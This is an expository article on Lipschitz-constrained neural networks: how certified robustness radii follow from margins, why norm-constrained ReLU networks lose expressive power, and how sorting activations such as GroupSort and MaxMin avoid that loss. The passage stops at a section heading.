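# Lipschitz-constrained neural networks and sorting activations for provable robustness

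## How a Lipschitz constant turns into a guarantee against small perturbations

A Lipschitz-constrained neural network is one whose output can change only at a limited rate as its input changes. This limit is called the Lipschitz constant. If a small change to an image can shrink the gap between a classifier's top two scores by at most a known amount, and the gap is larger than that amount, then the change can't alter the classifier's answer. Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down a version of the condition in 1864, in a study of Fourier series, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Its use in neural networks dates from the 2010s. The guarantee takes only a few lines of algebra to state, but building networks that satisfy the limit and still classify well is much harder. Many of them rely on an activation function (the simple nonlinear operation between two layers)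 that sorts its inputs, which Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2019).

The guarantee matters because ordinary networks fail under tiny changes to their inputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would make the network choose a particular wrong class, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They could solve this search only approximately, with a standard optimizer, but for every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that people could hardly see. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples. On AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065.

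Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. So a network can pass any number of tests with random noise and still be vulnerable to small adversarial changes.

Researchers then proposed many defences and judged most of them by running known attacks against them. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) reports that attackers broke one heuristic after another, and that many defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference for 2018 turned out to be inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced. A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another, whereas a certificate is a proof that covers every possible change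 to the input up to a stated size.

### Scores, distances and rates of change

A classifier with C classes maps an input x to a vector F(x) of C scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. Many networks end with a softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the certificate can use the scores from before the softmax.

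A guarantee against small perturbations depends on how their size is measured. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. The two can differ greatly. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, and if every one of them shifts by 1/255 (one brightness step in an ordinary image file), the ℓ∞ norm is 1/255, about 0.004, while the ℓ2 norm is √3072/255, about 0.217. A perturbation with the same ℓ2 norm that changes only one coordinate shifts it by about 55 brightness steps.

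The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The output never moves more than L times as far as the input. For a straight line such as 3x + 2 the constant is the slope, 3. The constant depends on which norms measure the two distances, so a figure for it means little unless the norms come with it. A function is L-Lipschitz if its constant is at most L, and a 1-Lipschitz network is one whose builders have made sure that its constant is at most 1. Strictly speaking the constant belongs to the scores: the predicted label jumps from one class to another at a decision boundary, and nothing that jumps can be Lipschitz.

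For smooth functions there is a second way to get at the same number. The Jacobian of F at x is the matrix of all partial derivatives, which describes how F responds to very small changes around x. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, build on the classical result that, in the ℓ2 norm,

L = the largest value, over all inputs x, of the norm of the Jacobian at x.

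The change in output between x and x′ is the sum of the small changes along the straight line between them. If the Jacobian's norm never exceeds L, each small change is at most L times the length of its step, so the total change is at most L times the distance from x to x′. The same bound holds for networks with kinks, such as those that use the ReLU activation max(0, x), because a Lipschitz function has a Jacobian almost everywhere and the exceptional points do not affect the result.

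The norm of a matrix here is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which equals its largest singular value. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b is therefore the spectral norm of W. The bias b doesn't affect it because b shifts every output by the same amount. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values √45 and √5, so its spectral norm is √45, or about 6.71, and it stretches vectors in the direction (1, 1) by this factor. If the ℓ∞ norm measures both input and output, the Lipschitz constant is instead the largest row sum of absolute values, which for the same matrix is 4 + 5 = 9.

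### From the margin to a certified radius

Suppose the score vector F as a whole is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. Let y be the predicted class and j any other class. An attacker who wants the network to predict j has to close the gap F_y(x) − F_j(x).

Write Δ for the change in the score vector, F(x + δ) − F(x). The Lipschitz condition limits its length to L‖δ‖. The gap between classes y and j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j, which is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. As long as this is smaller than the original gap, y stays ahead of j. The closest rival sets the limit for all of them, and its gap is the margin:

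certified radius in ℓ2 = margin / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this form of the result in 2018. Applying it to an input takes one run of the network, because the scores give the margin, and L is the same for every input and needs computing only once.

For example, suppose the two highest scores are 2.1 and 1.6, and L = 1. The margin is 0.5, so the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. In the worst case the bound allows, a perturbation of this length lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25, so both equal 1.85. Papers on image classifiers usually test at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. This input is certified at the first two radii but not at the third.

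#### When the factor is √2 and when it is 2

The factor √2 requires the whole score vector to be L-Lipschitz. In that case, the squared changes in the top score and its rival sum to at most (L‖δ‖)², so if one score changes by L‖δ‖, the other cannot change. If we know only that each score is L-Lipschitz separately, the top score can fall by L‖δ‖ while the rival rises by L‖δ‖. The gap can then shrink by 2L‖δ‖, and the radius is margin / (2L). In the example, the radius drops to 0.25, so the input no longer passes at 72/255 (about 0.282).

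Using √2 anyway would give a false guarantee, as an example with a single input number shows. Let the scores be F₁(x) = x and F₂(x) = −x, which are each 1-Lipschitz. At x = 0.25 the margin is 0.5, and the scores tie at x = 0, which is 0.25 away. The formula with √2 and L = 1 would certify a radius of 0.354, which is too large. The two scores taken together have a Lipschitz constant of √2, and using that value for L gives the correct radius of 0.25.

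One can also bound each score difference directly, which gives a guarantee at least as strong if the bounds are exact. Tsuzuku and colleagues used a version of this in their experiments, for networks whose last layer is linear. Let w_y and w_j be the rows of that layer's weight matrix for classes y and j, and let L_sub be the Lipschitz constant of the rest of the network. A perturbation δ can then shrink the gap between the two scores by at most L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖ · ‖δ‖, so two classes with similar rows get a smaller constant than two with opposite rows.

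#### The same argument in ℓ∞

If ℓ∞ measures both the input and the score vector, L limits the largest change in any single score. Every score may use up the limit at the same time, so there is no shared allowance to exploit, and the result is

certified radius in ℓ∞ = margin / (2L).

Brau and colleagues put both results in one formula for any ℓp norm, margin / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor 2^(1/q) is √2 for p = 2 (q = 2) and 2 for p = ∞ (q = 1).

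Anil and colleagues, who write K for the Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞, state that a network is robust to all perturbations smaller than ε if the margin exceeds Kε/2. This condition is wrong, because the margin must exceed 2Kε, as derived above. For a counterexample, take the scores x and −x with K = 1, where the input is one-dimensional and all the norms agree. At x = 0.25 the margin is 0.5, so the printed condition would certify every ε below 1, but a step of 0.3 to the left already changes the predicted class. The correct condition can also be written as "half the margin exceeds Kε", so the 2 was probably put on the wrong side of the inequality. Anyone who implements the printed formula will certify radii four times too large.

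#### Global and local constants

The earliest guarantee for individual inputs, given by Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used a local bound instead of a global constant. It bounds how steep each score difference F_y − F_j can become within a ball of radius R around the input. Dividing the score difference at the input by this bound gives a safe distance, provided the result does not exceed R, because the bound holds only inside the ball. One then picks the R that gives the largest safe distance. Their proof requires the scores to have continuous derivatives. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, weakened this requirement to Lipschitz continuity and recovered the older theorem as a special case.

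Hein and Andriushchenko argued against global constants, reasoning that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between classes. The sharp changes determine the global constant, which is therefore useless for an input in a flat region far from them. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. However, they worked out the local bound only for kernel methods and networks with a single hidden layer, and noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

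The objection is stronger against a network that has already been trained than against one designed around the limit, because a classifier can have the same slope almost everywhere. With two classes, suppose the difference between the scores is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Brau and colleagues point out that this function has slope exactly 1 almost everywhere and that its certificate equals the true distance to the boundary. So for any two-class boundary, there is a 1-Lipschitz function that produces that boundary and gives exact certificates. This does not show that training will find a function close to it.

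### What the certificate covers

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. It is sound if it never exceeds that distance, and tight if it comes close to it. Overestimating the Lipschitz constant L keeps the radius sound but makes it smaller, while underestimating L can make it unsound. Estimates of L from sampled gradients are therefore unsuitable for certification, because they approach L from below.

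The proof covers only perturbations within the certified radius. The prediction may change just outside it or hold for ten times the distance. Measuring perturbations in the ℓ2 norm also excludes many changes that people would consider trivial. Brightening every coordinate of a 32 × 32 colour image by 2/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 0.435, which exceeds the radius of 0.354 in the worked example, though hardly anyone would notice it. Small rotations and shifts can be much longer in ℓ2 because they alter many pixels at once.

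A certificate also does not mean that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues stress this difference between stability and correctness. If a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The calculation does not use the true label, so a deployed classifier can attach a radius to every new input. For the same reason, the size of the radii is a poor way to judge a classifier, since one that gives every input the same label has an infinite radius everywhere.

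For this reason researchers compare networks by certified accuracy (also called certified robust accuracy, or CRA), which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated ε. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 of those 80 have a radius of at least 36/255. Its clean accuracy, the share it classifies correctly without any perturbation, is 80%, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 is 60%. The 20 images it gets wrong don't count toward certified accuracy, however large their radii. The classifier that always answers "cat" has a certified accuracy of 10% at every ε on a test set with ten equally common classes.

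Certified accuracy at radius ε is a lower bound on the share of images for which the network is both correct and robust. Accuracy under an attack limited to the same ε is an upper bound, because every successful attack is a counterexample to robustness. A wide gap between the two can result from weak attacks, loose certificates, or both.

### Where the constant comes from

All of this needs a value for L. The usual source is the composition rule: if a network applies one function after another, its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of theirs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, include the proof, which takes two steps. The second function g moves its output at most Lip(g) times as far as its input moved, and its input, being the output of the first function f, moved at most Lip(f) times as far as x did. Hence

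Lip(g after f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f),

and the same step works for any number of layers. The rule holds in any norm, as long as the distance at the output of one layer is the distance at the input of the next. Two companion rules cover networks with branches. The constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so a residual block x + g(x), which adds a layer's output back to its input, has a constant of at most 1 + Lip(g). If two branches with constants L₁ and L₂ place their outputs side by side, the ℓ2 constant of the pair is at most √(L₁² + L₂²).

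Activations are rarely a problem here. ReLU has constant 1, and so does max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image. Luo and colleagues correct the constants that other papers had listed for the sigmoid and softmax, from 1 for both to the exact values of 1/4 and 1/2, respectively. The old values were safe to use but larger than necessary.

The weight matrices drive the product up. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues note in *Parseval Networks* (2017) that a network's constant can grow exponentially with its depth. For example, ten layers that each double distances give a bound of 1,024. Szegedy and colleagues had already calculated bounds for the eight AlexNet layers that have weights, ranging from 2.75 to 11. The product of these bounds is roughly 793,000, excluding the network's normalization layers. Scaman and Virmaux found 3.62 × 10⁷ using different weights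 for the same architecture. With a constant of that size, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 0.0000002, far less than one brightness step in one pixel.

AlexNet's large bound could mean that the network is unstable or that the bound is loose. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that any exist. Settling the question would require computing the exact Lipschitz constant, which Scaman and Virmaux proved is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. No method can do this in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

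The exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is hard to compute because the units can switch on and off in so many combinations. At any input, a ReLU unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, so the Jacobian of a two-layer network has the form M₂ · D · M₁, where M₁ and M₂ are the weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which units are on. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this product over all the patterns that some input can produce. Twenty hidden units allow about a million patterns, and each further unit doubles the count. Scaman and Virmaux showed that no efficient algorithm can compute the constant in general unless P = NP. They started from a known NP-hard problem, maximizing a convex quadratic function on a hypercube, and chose M₁ and M₂ so that the squared norm of M₂ · D · M₁ equals that function. A convex function on a cube reaches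 its maximum at a corner, and the corners are exactly the patterns of ones and zeros, so an efficient way to compute the Lipschitz constant would also solve the quadratic problem efficiently.

Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks with 20 units per layer on a synthetic surface with two input dimensions, few enough for a fine grid search to get close to the true Lipschitz constant. To see how far off the product of spectral norms is, they compared it with the grid search result and with SeqLip, their own sharper bound, which treats each pair of neighbouring layers together.

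| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At four layers the product is about 5 times too large, and at ten layers it is more than 1,100 times too large. The product multiplies each layer's maximum stretch, so it would be exact only if the direction one layer stretches most became, after the activation, the direction the next layer stretches most. In practice these directions do not align, and no actual input is stretched by the maximum at every layer.

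Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the sources of looseness in the guarantee for an ordinarily trained convolutional network. The layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times larger than their estimate of the true global constant. Replacing the global constant with the local one around each input gained a further factor of only 1.13, and the remaining gap to the smallest adversarial perturbation they could find was a factor of 1.82. These figures are rough, because they estimated the true constants from the steepest gradients found in a search. Still, for that network, most of the looseness came from multiplying the layers' constants, and very little came from using one constant for the whole input space, which had been Hein and Andriushchenko's concern.

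A network can also be certified by formal verification, which uses constraint solving to check whether any perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction, or by randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the predictions for many noisy copies of the input. The Lipschitz approach instead makes every layer 1-Lipschitz from the start. By the composition rule, the whole network is then 1-Lipschitz at any depth, so its constant doesn't have to be estimated.

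Fixing the Lipschitz constant L also makes the margin a measure of robustness. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 makes both the margin and L ten times larger, but leaves every prediction, every adversarial example and the certified radius unchanged. A large margin alone is therefore no evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers and one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The first classifier, an ordinary 56-layer residual network called ResNet-56, classifies the image with a margin of 10.2. In the direction in which the margin falls fastest, it reaches zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, half the smallest customary test radius, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. The second classifier, a 1-Lipschitz network, has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which by the formula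 corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The network with the smaller margin is thus more robust on this image, by a factor of more than three. The true factor is, if anything, larger, because the ResNet's prediction has already failed at 0.07, while the other network's prediction is guaranteed not to fail within 0.24. This is a single image, though, and it doesn't show how often each network is right.

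Even when the layers' Lipschitz constants multiply to 1, that product is only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If the layers' directions of greatest stretch don't align, as in an ordinary network, the scores change much more slowly than the bound allows. The margins are then small, and the certificate divides them by a bound larger than the network's actual Lipschitz constant.

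## Why norm-constrained ReLU networks lose expressive power

Small losses in each layer can leave a 1-Lipschitz network far below its bound. Suppose each of 20 layers has a norm of exactly 1 but shrinks the changes that actually reach it by 10%. After the last layer, the changes are about an eighth of their original size, and the certificates are about eight times smaller than the network's real sensitivity would justify. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) states that to model every 1-Lipschitz function, a network must be able to reach its bound as well as stay within it.

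Networks that combine norm-constrained weights with ReLU often can't do this. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) defines an activation as able to express a function if one can write the function using only that activation and 1-Lipschitz linear operations. Under this definition, ReLU cannot express the absolute value |x|, although |x| is 1-Lipschitz and has a single bend.

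### Gradient norm preservation

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposed Jacobian of each layer, from the output back to the input. If a layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, its Jacobian has a spectral norm of at most 1, so this multiplication never increases the gradient's ℓ2 norm. Gradient norm preservation is a stronger property, which requires the norm to stay the same.

A diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.5 is 1-Lipschitz, but it shrinks the gradient (0, 1) to (0, 0.5). An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every gradient. ReLU leaves a gradient's entries unchanged at units that are on and sets them to zero at units that are off. If the gradient (3, 4), of length 5, reaches two units and the second is off, it becomes (3, 0), of length 3. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, call this shrinkage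 gradient norm attenuation.

For a network with a single output, the length of the gradient with respect to the input is the function's slope in its steepest direction. If the last weight matrix is a row of length 1 and every earlier layer preserves the gradient's length, this slope is exactly 1, and any layer that shortens the gradient lowers it.

### The absolute value

Two ReLU units are enough to compute the absolute value:

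|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A ReLU network can compute |x| with two hidden units. Its first weight matrix is the column (1, −1), which sends x to (x, −x), and its second is the row (1, 1), which adds the two units' outputs. Each matrix has spectral norm √2, so multiplying the layer norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, although the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1. Reducing both norms to 1 requires dividing each matrix by √2, and the network then computes |x|/2.

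At x = 1, the gradient loses half its length in two steps as it passes backwards through the network. It starts as the output row (0.707, 0.707), which has length 1. The second unit is off, so ReLU zeroes the second entry and leaves (0.707, 0), which has length 0.707. The first weight matrix then keeps only the component along its column (0.707, −0.707), which is 0.5.

Halving the slope leaves every prediction unchanged but halves the certified radius. For example, if the score difference between two classes is |x| − 1, the decision boundary is at the points −1 and 1. The input 0 is at distance 1 from the boundary, and with the exact function its certified radius is also 1. The norm-constrained network can represent |x|/2 − 1/2, which has the same boundary but gives a certified radius of only 0.5.

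The gap between a network's layer bound and its actual Lipschitz constant also compounds with depth. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the tent function 1/2 − |x − 1/2| on the interval from 0 to 1, which two ReLU units compute with a layer bound of 2. Applying the function a second time changes nothing, because its outputs lie between 0 and 1/2, where it returns its input. A chain of ten copies therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its layer bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

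### The theorem and its premises

The first theorem of Anil and colleagues shows that rearranging the units does not solve the problem. It applies to single-output networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz, monotonic (never decreasing as their input grows) and elementwise (each unit's output depends only on that unit's input). If such a network's gradient has length 1 at almost every input, the network is linear, apart from a constant that the biases add.

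The proof starts at the output. Let w be the last weight matrix, which is a single row, D the diagonal matrix of the slopes of the last activations, and J the Jacobian of everything before them. The gradient is w · D · J, and

1 = ‖w D J‖ ≤ ‖w D‖ · ‖J‖ ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖D‖ · ‖J‖ ≤ 1.

The chain begins and ends with 1, so all the inequalities are equalities, and in particular ‖w D‖ = ‖w‖ = 1. Squaring both lengths and subtracting gives

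Σ wᵢ² (1 − dᵢ²) = 0,

where dᵢ is the slope of unit i. No slope exceeds 1 in size, so no term is negative and every term must be zero. Each unit therefore has either no weight in the output or a slope of 1 or −1. A monotonic activation cannot have slope −1, so every unit that affects the output has slope 1 at almost every input and merely adds a constant. The last two weight matrices then merge into one linear layer, and the same argument removes the remaining activations one by one.

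Without the limit on the weights, the network with norms of √2 can compute |x| exactly. The product of its norms is 2, however, so proving that its Lipschitz constant is 1 requires a sharper bound. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, examined a bound that treats two layers together and takes the steepest slope over all on-off patterns of the hidden units. For |x|, the patterns give slopes of 1, −1, 0 and 0, so the bound is 1. The bound can still be loose, because it also counts patterns that no input produces. For example, the function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 outside. Its two units are never on together, but the bound includes that pattern and is therefore 2.

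Shi and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks. Their bound leaves out any combination of units in which two have exactly opposite weights and biases, because such units cannot be positive together. The bound is 1 for the tent function and for any number of copies in a chain. They also prove that deeper ReLU networks can approximate sufficiently smooth functions to any accuracy while this bound stays fixed. However, the bound still counts other combinations of units that cannot be positive together, and it is also 2 for the function with the flat middle.

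Steeper activations don't help, since they only move the excess from the weights into the activations. Having several outputs doesn't help either. The theorem does fail for vector outputs, since the map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, ReLU(x₂)) is nonlinear and has a Jacobian of norm 1 everywhere. But a certificate depends on the gap between two scores, and that gap divided by √2 is the single output of a norm-constrained network with one more layer, the single row (1, −1)/√2, so the theorem still applies to it.

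Monotonicity is easier to give up. If the activation is |x| itself, its slope is always 1 or −1, so the sum in the proof is zero, yet the function is still nonlinear. The activation doesn't have to be elementwise either. It can rearrange the values among the units in an order that depends on the input. Its Jacobian is then a permutation matrix instead of a diagonal one, and multiplying w by a permutation never changes its length. Sorting is one such activation, and Anil and colleagues chose it as their remedy. Both changes keep the simple product of layer norms as a valid and reachable bound.

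The theorem also assumes a plain chain of layers. Brau and colleagues note that its conclusion need not hold for residual networks that use ReLU. For example, x − 2 · ReLU(x) equals −|x|.

### What the weights have to look like

The second theorem of Anil and colleagues applies to networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. In such a network, one can replace every weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function the network computes.

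The idea is that if a gradient keeps its length when backpropagated through a matrix, it has no component in any direction that the matrix shrinks. To first order, the output then doesn't depend on how the matrix acts in those directions, so raising their singular values to 1 should not change the output. The published proof moves from the old matrix to the new one along a straight line, but it justifies a zero rate of change only at the starting point and doesn't explain why the rate stays zero along the rest of the line.

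The theorem suggests using only orthogonal matrices, or matrices with orthonormal rows or columns where a layer changes the number of units. This restriction does not reduce the set of functions with gradients of length 1 that the network can represent. The theorem does not guarantee the same for 1-Lipschitz functions with smaller gradients.

Spectral normalization divides each matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value, which is a weaker constraint than requiring every singular value to equal 1. The others can also equal 1, but Anil and colleagues found that they rarely all do in practice. They compared spectral normalization with orthogonal weights on a task whose ideal solution is a cone of slope 1. The orthogonal networks came closer to the cone in fewer training steps, and their advantage grew with the number of input dimensions. Orthogonal weights alone are not enough, because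 orthogonal matrices have norm 1 and the first theorem still applies to them. The activation must also preserve the gradient's norm.

### A hard limit in ℓ∞ and a softer one in ℓ2

A year before these theorems, Huster and colleagues proved a limit for networks with weights constrained in ℓ∞, where the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. The absolute value function has a layer bound of 2 here too, because the column (1, −1) has norm 1 and the row (1, 1) has norm 2.

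Their proof tracks how much a function's slope varies along a line through the input space. The function's intrinsic variability is the sum of all the changes in slope along the line, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the intrinsic variability is 4. A straight line of slope 1 has an intrinsic variability of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Applying ReLU to that line gives a slope that changes once, from 0 to 1, so the intrinsic variability is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 again. ReLU never raises intrinsic variability. A weighted sum of functions has at most the correspondingly weighted sum of their intrinsic variabilities, and the row sums of the weight matrix limit how large that can be. A network whose layer norms multiply to k therefore has an intrinsic variability of at most 2k, however many layers or units it has.

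With k = 1, the limit is 2. The function c · |x| has a variability of 4c, so the steepest absolute value function such a network can produce, at any depth, is |x|/2. The restriction is more severe for functions that oscillate. The slope of sin(x) changes by a total of 4 over each period, so ten periods need a layer bound of at least 20, although the function is 1-Lipschitz. A certificate that divides by 20 is therefore 20 times too small for this function.

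Huster and colleagues also argue that the limit applies to ℓ2, on the grounds that the spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. That inequality is false, since the column vector (1, 1) has spectral norm √2 and ℓ∞ norm 1. Even if it held, the ℓ∞ networks would be a subset of the ℓ2 networks, and a limit on what a subset can express need not apply to the larger set.

In ℓ2, a deep enough ReLU network can come close to |x| on any bounded interval. The first layer places the number line in a plane, and each hidden layer has two units. One has a bias large enough to keep it always on, so it passes its coordinate along. The other replaces negative values of its coordinate with 0. The plane is first rotated so that the left half of the number line points at a small angle θ below the first unit's axis. Clipping the negative coordinate moves that half onto the axis, which turns it by θ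 and multiplies its length by cos θ. The right half lies above the axis and doesn't change. The next layer rotates the plane by θ and repeats the step. After 100 layers with θ = 1.8°, the left half has turned through 180° and lies on top of the right half, with cos(1.8°)¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, of its original length. The position along the axis is now x for positive inputs and about 0.95 · |x| for negative ones, and every weight matrix has norm 1.

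The first theorem of Anil and colleagues only says that the slope cannot be exactly 1 on both sides, so this does not contradict it. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) made the statement more precise. A norm-constrained ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, and the paper proved that its gradient can have norm 1 on at most one of them. This limits which functions the network can represent exactly, and it holds for weight constraints in every ℓp norm with p greater than 1, including ℓ∞. The paper also showed that such networks fail to approximate some functions, but proved this only for ℓ∞.

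In practice, the extra depth helps trained networks only slightly. Anil and colleagues trained ℓ2-constrained networks to make the output at the centre of a sphere of radius 1 differ as much as possible from the average output on its surface. A 1-Lipschitz function, such as a cone of slope 1, can reach a difference of 1. In 128 dimensions, ReLU networks reached 0.51 at depth 3 and 0.60 at depth 7. In 512 dimensions, they reached 0.46 and 0.49.

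### Whether a classifier needs the full slope

One can object that these tests demand a slope of 1 everywhere, which classification doesn't. Huster and colleagues themselves constructed a function which shows that certificates on given data don't require a steep slope everywhere. Suppose any two examples from different classes lie more than a distance c apart. The score is 1 at every example of one class and −1 at every example of the other, moves towards 0 at a rate of 2/c, and is flat at 0 from a distance of c/2 onwards. This function certifies every example out to a radius of c/2. For 95% of the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.06 away in ℓ2, which gives a radius of 2.03. For CIFAR-10 the distance is 4.58 and the radius 2.29. Huster and colleagues acknowledge that the function would probably do badly on new images.

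They do require it between each example and the edge of its certified ball, where this function is as steep as its Lipschitz constant allows. The same holds in general for two classes with a 1-Lipschitz score difference. The score difference falls to zero along the straight line from an input to the nearest point of the decision boundary, so its size at the input is the length of that line times the average rate of fall. That size is also the certified radius. If the average rate is 0.6, the certificate covers 60% of the true distance.

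So a classifier needs the full slope only along these paths. But where the boundary bends, paths from different inputs run in different directions, and a piecewise-linear score needs several pieces of slope 1 to certify all of these inputs fully. Neumayer and colleagues proved that a norm-constrained ReLU network has at most one such piece, so it must fall short of slope 1 on some of the paths, though their result does not establish by how much.

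Anil and colleagues measured the shortfall on MNIST. They trained a ReLU network and a sorting network, both with orthogonal weights and scaled to be 10-Lipschitz, and computed the singular values of each network's Jacobian at the training images. The largest singular value was close to 10 for the sorting network but nearer 8 for the ReLU network. The ReLU network's singular values were spread between 4 and 8, while the sorting network's were concentrated between 9 and 10. The ReLU network may be steeper at other inputs, but at the training images it leaves at least about a fifth of the permitted slope unused, and more in most directions.

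Anil and colleagues also measured how often each ReLU unit was active. In networks without a Lipschitz constraint, almost no units were active for more than 40% of the training images. Tightening the constraint made units active for more of the images, as one would expect if training keeps units active to let the gradient through. At worst, about 10% of a constrained network's units were active for every image. Such units add no nonlinearity on the training data. Anil and colleagues say it is unclear how this affects what the networks can represent.

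ReLU reduces clean accuracy much less than it reduces the slope. In a separate comparison of three-layer MNIST classifiers with orthogonal weights, the test error was 1.54% with ReLU and 1.25% with an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs, a difference of 29 images in the test set of 10,000. Anil and colleagues tried Lipschitz constants from 0.1 to 100 for these classifiers. A network with a large constant can make up for a low slope by scaling up its scores, but this scaling does not change the certified radius.

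## Activations that sort

Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort as a replacement for ReLU. It splits the values in a layer into groups of a chosen size and sorts each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two, and FullSort treats the whole layer as one group. Sorting in ascending or descending order doesn't change what a network can compute, because the next weight matrix can reverse the order. In the examples below, the largest value comes first.

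Suppose a layer's values are (3, −1, 2, 5). MaxMin leaves the pair (3, −1) as it is and swaps (2, 5), giving (3, −1, 5, 2). FullSort gives (5, 3, 2, −1). Both only reorder the values, whereas ReLU would replace the −1 with 0.

A small change to this input doesn't alter the order, so MaxMin's third output equals the fourth input and its fourth output equals the third input. The Jacobian therefore has the rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0). This is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a gradient by such a matrix only reorders its entries, which leaves every p-norm unchanged because p-norms don't depend on the order of the entries. In the earlier example, ReLU cut the gradient (3, 4) to (3, 0). MaxMin turns it into (3, 4) or (4, 3), both of length 5.

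GroupSort has no Jacobian where two values in a group are equal, but it is still continuous there because swapping equal values doesn't change the output. Since GroupSort is continuous everywhere and its Jacobian has norm 1 almost everywhere, it is 1-Lipschitz.

MaxMin preserves the length of gradients but not always the distances between inputs. For example, it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart, to (1, 0). Some loss of this kind is unavoidable in a nonlinear activation, because a map from a space to itself that preserves every ℓ2 distance must be linear, apart from an added constant.

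### An activation from 2016

MaxMin is older than GroupSort. Chernodub and Nowicki (2016), in *Norm-preserving Orthogonal Permutation Linear Unit Activation Functions (OPLU)*, introduced it to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding in very deep and recurrent networks, and did not discuss robustness. They rejected the absolute value as an alternative, saying it converges poorly because it isn't monotonic. They also advised against groups larger than two, expecting that tying many units together would lead to overfitting.

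Chernodub and Nowicki tested OPLU in small experiments. In a standard convolutional network for MNIST, they replaced the single ReLU layer with OPLU and reached an average accuracy of 99.06% over ten training runs, compared with 99.10% for ReLU. The weights in that test were not orthogonal, so it provides little evidence about norm preservation. They also trained a recurrent network, starting from orthogonal weights, to add two marked numbers in a long sequence. With sequences of up to 70 steps, OPLU's best runs slightly beat those of tanh, an S-shaped activation. At 100 steps, OPLU's best success rate was 16%, compared with 98% for tanh. They could not explain the failure. Preserving the gradient's length evidently doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

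### The absolute value without the loss

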